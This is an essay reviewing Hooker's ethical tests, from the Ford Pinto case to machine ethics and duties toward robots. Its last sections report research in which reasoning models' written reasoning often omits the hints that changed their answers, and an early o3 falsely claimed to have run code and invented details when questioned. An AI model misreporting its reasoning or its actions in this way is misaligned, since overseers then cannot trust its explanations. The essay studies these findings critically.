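In Chapter 12, Hooker resolves the Ford Pinto case, which he thinks is fairly straightforward once the tests are in place. Even a low-speed rear-end collision could push the car's fuel tank against studs on the rear axle housing, puncturing the tank. According to Hooker, Ford could have fixed this for $11 a car but decided that the cost outweighed the benefit. The calculation comes from an internal Ford memo and appeared in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977), part of the American magazine Mother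 Jones' coverage of the affair.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137 million** |

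On these figures, the change would have cost almost three times what it was worth. But the result depends on the dollar value assigned to each death. Costs and benefits would have been equal at about $690,000 per death, with everything else unchanged. So a person could apply the utilitarian test and still reject Ford's conclusion just by valuing lives more highly.

Hooker doesn't dispute the price, but he thinks Ford's managers, whom he considers conscientious, made the mistake of applying only one of the tests. They knew and acknowledged that people would die or suffer serious injury if Ford didn't recall the cars. They couldn't know which people, but joint autonomy applies even when no one can tell in advance who the victims will be, as when someone throws a bomb into a crowd. Their decision therefore violated autonomy unless the drivers and passengers had knowingly and rationally consented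 to the risk. People who ride in a sound car accept a known risk, but Hooker argues that they don't accept the risk of a defect they haven't heard about. Ford's plan thus fails the autonomy test, whatever the financial costs and benefits.

Hooker admits he glosses over some details, and he doesn't apply the generalization test in the essay. Ford's plan may fail that test too. If every carmaker left dangerous defects unfixed whenever repairs looked too expensive, buyers would stop trusting new cars, and Ford was counting on their trust.

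### What the memo covered

Hooker tells the standard version of the Pinto story, and part of it is wrong. In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, concluded that the famous memo can't show that Ford weighed lives against dollars when it designed the car.

The memo's heading refers to the "static rollover test" in a federal safety standard, so the memo was about fuel leaking from vehicles that roll over, whereas the scandal was about Pintos hit from behind. The memo also covered 12.5 million vehicles, including 1.5 million light trucks, while Ford built only about 3.2 million Pintos in ten years. Hooker therefore mistakenly treats the 180 deaths as a forecast for the Pinto and $11 as the price of fixing its tank.

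But other evidence counts against Ford. Its own crash tests showed that a rear-end collision could puncture the tank. A 1971 company report recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to install protective parts that cost $4 to $8 a car. Schwartz also studied the record of a lawsuit over a 1972 crash that killed a Pinto's driver and badly burned Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger. According to the evidence in that case, a stronger bumper, a smoother axle housing and some reinforcement would have made the car somewhat safer for a total of $9. Schwartz found it plausible that Ford rejected these changes because of their cost, knowing that this would put more customers' lives at risk. A California appeals court went further and condemned Ford's "callous indifference to public safety". Schwartz cautions that the court had to interpret the evidence as favorably as possible to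 the plaintiffs because they had won at trial.

Hooker's argument can still hold after this correction, because it doesn't depend on the figure of 180. It requires only that the managers couldn't rationally deny that their decision would kill somebody. Ford's managers probably couldn't, since they had the crash test results and millions of cars were on the road.

### Did the drivers consent?

Consent is the harder question, because the Pinto doesn't seem to have been unusually dangerous overall. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), an article on blame and risk in the case, repeats Schwartz's statistics. There were 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year for every million Pintos in operation, against 7.3 for all compacts and subcompacts and 6.8 for all vehicles. The Pinto's overall death rate was 8.7 percent below the subcompact average in 1975 and 4.7 percent below it in 1976. But from 1975 to 1980,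 its death rate in fires after rear-end collisions was about a fifth higher than that of other small cars. That comparison is uncertain, because it includes the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank in the rear, and later Pintos that Ford had improved.

People who bought a Pinto therefore faced about the risk they would have expected from a small, cheap car. Hooker can reply that they accepted the ordinary risks of a small car, not the risk of this particular defect. But every car has weak points, and the manufacturer knows more about them than the buyer does. A slightly thinner door will also kill somebody if enough people drive the car, and dealers don't tell buyers about such things. If not knowing about a weakness invalidates consent, almost every carmaker violates its customers' autonomy.

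Hooker avoids this conclusion by distinguishing defective cars from nondefective ones, so his verdict depends on what counts as a defect. *Polishing up the Pinto* points out that regulators often find a product defective even though it satisfies federal standards, so meeting those standards doesn't show that a car is nondefective. One natural definition of a defect is a weakness that would be cheap to fix compared with the harm it does. But to apply that definition, Ford would have to do another cost-benefit calculation, and Hooker brought in autonomy because he thought such calculations weren't enough.

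He could instead say that a weakness is a defect if buyers would be surprised to learn of it. Then Ford might have met the autonomy test by warning customers about the tank and letting them decide. Schlossberger's *The Right to an Unsafe Car* (2013) examines the Pinto as a question of consumer choice and distinguishes three types of autonomy. On Hooker's account, though, warning buyers wouldn't be enough, because passengers also have to consent, and a passenger such as a 13-year-old in someone else's car won't have read the warning in the sales documents.

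Dennis Gioia, the Ford manager who took years to change his mind about the Pinto case, might have found the tests useful. *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, his article on the affair, analyzes it in terms of scripts, the learned routines that people follow in familiar situations without much thought. The tests can't help someone who is following a script until something makes them stop and think. But if Gioia had stopped to apply the autonomy test, he would have had to ask what the people in the cars knew. He drove a Pinto himself, which shows that he was sincere but doesn't help Ford's case, because he presumably knew about the fuel tank and Ford's customers didn't.

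## What does the book say about ethical machines?

Hooker derives his ethical tests from what it is to act for reasons. The derivation doesn't require the agent to be human, so he can end *Taking Ethics Seriously* with machines. Chapter 14, whose opening appears in O'Reilly's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, begins with the popular fear that machines will take over as they become more autonomous. For example, self-driving cars might decide where we should go, or machines might design themselves and create superintelligence. Hooker thinks much of this fear comes from picturing an autonomous machine as one that is out of control, "like a bull on the rampage". He means another kind of autonomy, which he considers much less threatening.

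### Independence and autonomy

Hooker argued for this view at length in the 2018 version of *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, and again with Kim in the revised version AI Magazine published in 2019. Hooker and Kim complain that most definitions of an autonomous machine describe only independence. One that AI researchers often cite describes a machine acting "in pursuit of its own agenda", and a California law on self-driving cars defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive without a human actively controlling or monitoring it. An independent machine may be dangerous even if people choose its goals. For example, a caregiver robot told to make dinner could put its owner's cat in the microwave.

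True autonomy also requires rationality. Hooker and Kim imagine a child who answers that 2 + 2 = 5 and insists that this is his autonomous choice. They think the child misunderstands autonomy, as does a student who "autonomously" decides that it is ethical to harm the innocent. A truly autonomous machine acts on coherent reasons of its own. Since Hooker's tests are conditions for reasons to be coherent, such a machine can't act unethically. It won't lie to us for convenience, and it won't take over, because that would violate our autonomy. Hooker and Kim don't say that anyone should build one, only that if machines are going to be independent, laws and standards should make sure they are also truly autonomous.

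Hooker's main example is a household robot that neglects to do the dishes. When its owner asks why, the robot answers that its joints are starting to rust and that washing dishes would probably make this worse. Asked how it knows about the rust, it explains that its mechanic found the problem at a checkup and advised it to avoid water until it could get a rustproof coating. Hooker says that an owner who can routinely have exchanges like this with the robot can rationally regard it as an agent. The robot doesn't need to have feelings or even to be unpredictable. An owner who could deduce all its behavior from its program could still explain that behavior by the robot's reasons.

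Hooker is less sure that the owner *must* regard the robot as an agent. The owner might talk with the robot as if it were an agent while thinking of it as only a clever machine. Hooker answers that people who choose to interact with machines as agents are rationally committed to regarding them as agents, and he supposes that we will choose to. But then an owner who only gives orders and never asks for reasons might owe the robot nothing. Hooker knows the danger and points out that people have refused to see humans of other races and religions as moral agents.

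### What people and machines owe each other

If the robot is an agent, its owner must not lie to it merely for convenience. The owner also must not throw it away when a newer model comes out, or lock it in a closet during a holiday if it has been behaving properly. If it destroys the furniture whenever the owner is away, and does nothing else, the owner may lock it up, because this prevents only unethical behavior. If it wrecks the living room between chores, the owner should instead install a fix that stops only the wrecking. The owner may also power it down for repairs, since a fully autonomous robot would consent to repairs that it needed to do its duties.

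Hooker doubts that we have any utilitarian duties to machines as we normally conceive them, because they may not be enough like sentient beings. So a robot's owner may have to keep it running without having to care whether it is happy. Hooker sees that this could leave us with a growing population of obsolete machines that we can't ethically get rid of. He considers building mortality into them, but a machine smart enough to be autonomous might also be smart enough to repair itself.

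These duties may be easier to escape than Hooker suggests. He says makers can give machines any personality and ethical goals they like without compromising the machines' autonomy, because nature and society do the same to us. A manufacturer could therefore build robots that agree to be scrapped when a new model arrives. If that agreement counts as informed consent, scrapping them violates none of these duties. Most people would be uneasy about a company that raised human servants to feel this way, and Hooker's tests don't clearly explain why.

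When a machine goes wrong, Hooker would rather ask which incentives lead to good results than whether the machine or its designer is "responsible", because physical and social factors determine what every agent does. For designers, he suggests strict liability, the doctrine in American law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products however carefully they designed them. The price of the product then includes the cost of its defects, which may lead to more sensible decisions about what to make and buy. The proposal doesn't depend on his theory of agency, since a court could apply it to a robot that nobody thinks is an agent.

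### The patient who refuses her medication

Hooker claims that future reasoning machines would be bound by the tests. He and Kim also claim that designers can use the tests now. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, they treat the human programmer as the agent, so the question is whether a person can ethically put a given instruction into a machine. Instructions suit the tests well because they already have the form of action plans, with the "if" part giving the reasons.

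Hooker and Kim's main example, adapted from Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, is a robot that gives out medication in a nursing home. The Andersons train a machine on the judgments of professional ethicists. In their original case, a patient refuses a drug that would make her slightly more comfortable, and the machine must decide whether to notify an overseer. Their system gives notifying +1 for benefit and −2 for autonomy, and reverses the signs for staying silent. The Andersons consider silence the right answer. Hooker and Kim object that these numbers come from intuition, and that reporting a refusal doesn't necessarily violate autonomy.

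In the 2019 article, they check the instruction against the autonomy principle and revise it.

| Instruction | Situation | Does it respect autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| If the patient refuses the medication, inform the nursing staff. | The patient wants her refusal kept secret. | Yes. Nobody forces her to take the drug, and her wish for secrecy is a desire, not an action plan. |
| The same | Without the drug she will become disoriented. The staff confine disoriented patients, and she plans to go out. | No. Informing the staff interferes with her plan to leave the building. |
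| If the patient refuses, and she gave informed consent to this policy when she voluntarily entered the home, inform the nursing staff. | The same | Yes, because she consented. |

The comparison helps a designer see what to ask about. The first instruction looks harmless until we know what the nurses will do with the information. But the revised instruction may not go far enough, since the patient has consented to the robot informing the staff, but the staff interfere with her plan by locking the door. Her consent should presumably cover that too. She also needs realistic alternatives to the home, which many patients don't have. Hooker and Kim concede that a realistic setting may call for further refinements.

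The instruction also has to pass the other tests. If every nursing-home robot reported every refusal, some patients would probably learn to hide pills under their tongues, making the reports less useful. Hooker's method relies on observation to settle questions such as whether enough patients would do this to defeat the purpose.

### The tests in logical notation

Hooker, Kim and Donaldson developed this division between principles and facts in papers from 2018 to 2021. They were responding to work on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. Some researchers have machines learn those values by observing people. Kim and colleagues object that what people do can't by itself show what anyone ought to do. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users and began posting racist and misogynistic messages after some of those users did.

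They propose to take the principles from ethical theory and use observation only to find out whether an action satisfies them. To separate the two jobs, they write the principles in quantified modal logic, which adds symbols for notions such as possibility to the ordinary logic of "all" and "some". An action plan passes the generalization test if and only if this is true:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

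| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | the agent whose plan we are testing |
| C(a) | the reasons in the plan apply to a |
| A(a) | a takes the action |
| ∀x | for every agent x |
| C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) | x regards the reasons as justifying the action (this is not logical implication) |
| ∧ | and |
| P(…) | it is physically possible that … |
| ◇ₐ | a can rationally believe that … |

In words, the agent must be able to believe rationally that everyone could have the same plan while the agent's reasons still apply and the agent takes the action. The symbol ◇ₐ requires only that rationality doesn't compel the agent to deny that this situation is possible, which is weaker than requiring proof that it is.

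Kim and colleagues apply the formula to someone who steals a watch from an open display. The two reasons in the thief's plan are wanting an item on display in a shop and being able to get away with stealing it. They write "an item" because the thief's justification doesn't depend on the item being a watch. If everyone with these reasons stole, shops would install security measures and the thief could no longer get away with it. The formula is therefore false for this plan, and the theft is unethical.

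We can't work out from the logic how shops would react. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners what they would do if theft became widespread. *Taking Principles Seriously* calls the formula for a particular plan its "test proposition". For the plan to be ethical, its test proposition must be true, and surveys, observation or machine learning provide evidence of whether it is.

This division of labor is neat, but P causes a problem in the formula. It is surely *physically possible* for shop owners to do nothing and leave their watches on open display, however unlikely that is. Kim and colleagues can't easily exclude unlikely outcomes, because they count one in their example of the driver and the pedestrian. There, braking respects the autonomy of the driver behind because a safe stop is possible, "even if this is improbable". By that standard, the thief passes the test too. Kim and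 colleagues could replace "possible" with something like "reasonably likely", but then they would have to say how likely, and the verdict on the driver might change.

Kim and colleagues say that they borrow the notation only for precision and don't define a deductive system, so there are no rules a computer could use to derive a verdict from a plan and a list of facts. Other researchers have tried to supply such rules for Kant's own principle. Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) implements a version of that principle in Isabelle/HOL, a program for constructing and checking proofs. Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a logic with its own rules of inference for causes and purposes, and uses it to prove that certain acts are impermissible.

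In one of Olson's proofs, Karli wants to travel and gets the money by promising to repay it, which she doesn't intend to do. The proof relies on three facts about the world: somebody else also wants travel money, a promise gets them money only if the lender believes it, and lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. If everyone who wanted travel money made false promises, Karli's promise wouldn't work, yet by acting on her plan she wills that it does.

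Olson derives the contradiction step by step, whereas Kim and colleagues leave the reader to see it. But the third fact is clearly too strong, since real lenders still trust people after an occasional default. Olson acknowledges this and wants to add terms such as "few" and "most". Olson also has to supply a description of each act, and admits that a murder might pass if described as destroying a collection of cells. So a full proof system still needs outside help with the facts and the agent's real reasons, as Hooker's tests do.

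The autonomy principle has drawn a different objection. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, imagines two guests at a party who both want the last slice of brie. The guest who reaches the table first thwarts the other's plan but does nothing wrong, so McDonald finds the principle too restrictive. Hooker could reply that the slower guest planned to take the brie only if it was still there. That is a sensible description of most such plans, but it also means that a designer can often remove a conflict by adding a condition to somebody else's plan, and the formula provides no test for when that is legitimate.

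McDonald also doubts that AI systems can judge what it is rational to believe or imagine a world in which everyone follows the same plan. The doubt about imagination is much less convincing now, because current language models readily discuss what would happen if every ambulance used its siren all the time. Neither doubt was ever a strong objection to the proposal for designers, since people can evaluate the test propositions before they install the instructions.

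Designers face a more serious limit. According to Kim and colleagues, the part of a system that makes ethically relevant decisions must consist of explicit rules. Many modern systems rely on neural networks, which learn from examples and don't contain a readable list of reasons. Hooker and Kim suggest treating "if the network recommends this, do it" as the action plan. For an ambulance, the designer would then have to work out what would happen if every ambulance followed the network. They admit this could be difficult because it is hard to see how a network reaches its decisions.

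### Does the argument make machines safer?

Hooker's claim that a truly autonomous machine is ethical is true by definition if we accept his account of action, so it can't reassure us about any actual machine. If an independent robot starts deceiving its owners, Hooker can say that it wasn't truly autonomous, but its owners are no better off. In the 2018 version, he writes that a machine with a full store of ethical knowledge won't reprogram itself to get around ethics, because that would be unethical. This is reassuring only if we already know that the machine will go on being ethical.

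Hooker recognizes the risk. In the same paper he compares building autonomous machines with raising children, says that some will turn out to be "clever scoundrels", and calls for safeguards against malfunction. But by his own definition, a machine isn't autonomous while it is behaving like a scoundrel. The safeguards are for machines that we tried to make autonomous but failed, and we would need them just as much without his theory.

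Hooker and Kim anticipate the complaint that they offer no engineering solution, and answer that the first step is a better concept of autonomy. This answer is reasonable, since lawmakers who define autonomy as the absence of human control may not ask whether a machine can give reasons. But a concept helps with safety only if somebody can tell which machines it applies to. Hooker and Kim give some guidance by requiring the machine to explain its actions and test its own plans, which they call an "extremely daunting challenge".

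The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that nobody should build Kantian machines, even if they could. According to White's *Autonomous Reboot*, Tonkens thinks that building one would violate Kant's ethics because we would be treating a moral agent merely as a means. He also argues that a Kantian agent must be free to act immorally, while machine ethicists want a robot that always behaves well. And a Kantian machine would need rights and status like ours, which he assumes machine ethicists don't want to grant. White accepts that conclusion and argues that we must grant rights to the right kinds of machines.

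Hooker has answers to most of this. He accepts that we would owe machines duties. His idea of freedom doesn't require that a machine could have done otherwise, only that we can explain its behavior by its reasons. His autonomy principle doesn't rule out building a machine as a means to our ends, because it forbids interfering with an agent's plans, and a machine that doesn't exist yet has none. But the principle leaves out Kant's idea that we must treat agents as ends in themselves, and so apparently loses the reason that idea gives us to hesitate before manufacturing a being to do our dishes.

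### Machines that give reasons

In June 2018, Hooker wrote that "no machine today is autonomous in this sense", and that self-driving cars and similar machines were merely programmed. He also thought that truly autonomous machines might be "just over the horizon". Today's language models can easily hold the conversation about the dishes. If it is rational to regard any machine that routinely gives sensible answers to "why?" as an agent, then it is already rational to regard these models as agents.

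But the robot's answer about rust explains its behavior only if the rust influenced that behavior. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and selected the cases where adding the hint changed a model's answer to the one hinted at. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 percent.

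Hooker could point out that he distinguishes reasons from causes, and that people are often wrong about what makes them act. So a mismatch between a machine's written reasoning and what produced its answer doesn't automatically disqualify it. But he also requires an action plan to contain the agent's real reasons in full generality. If a model switches its answer because of a hint, its real plan is something like "if the question comes with a hint, follow it". An inspector who read only the written reasoning would apply the three tests to a different plan, and could pass a machine that should fail.

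Models can also misstate what they have done. In 2025 the research group Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model and found that it often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned these claims, it sometimes defended them by inventing further details, such as having run the code on a laptop. This is like the household robot explaining that its mechanic had advised it to avoid water when it had never seen a mechanic. The owner would find the explanation coherent and would have to call the mechanic to discover that it was false.

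Hooker's 2018 remark is therefore out of date about what machines can say, but these results give little reason to think that the models tested were truly autonomous. Newer models may report their reasons more faithfully. To find out, people have to compare a model's stated reasons with its behavior when circumstances change, as Chen and colleagues did. Hooker's household robot counts as autonomous without that comparison.
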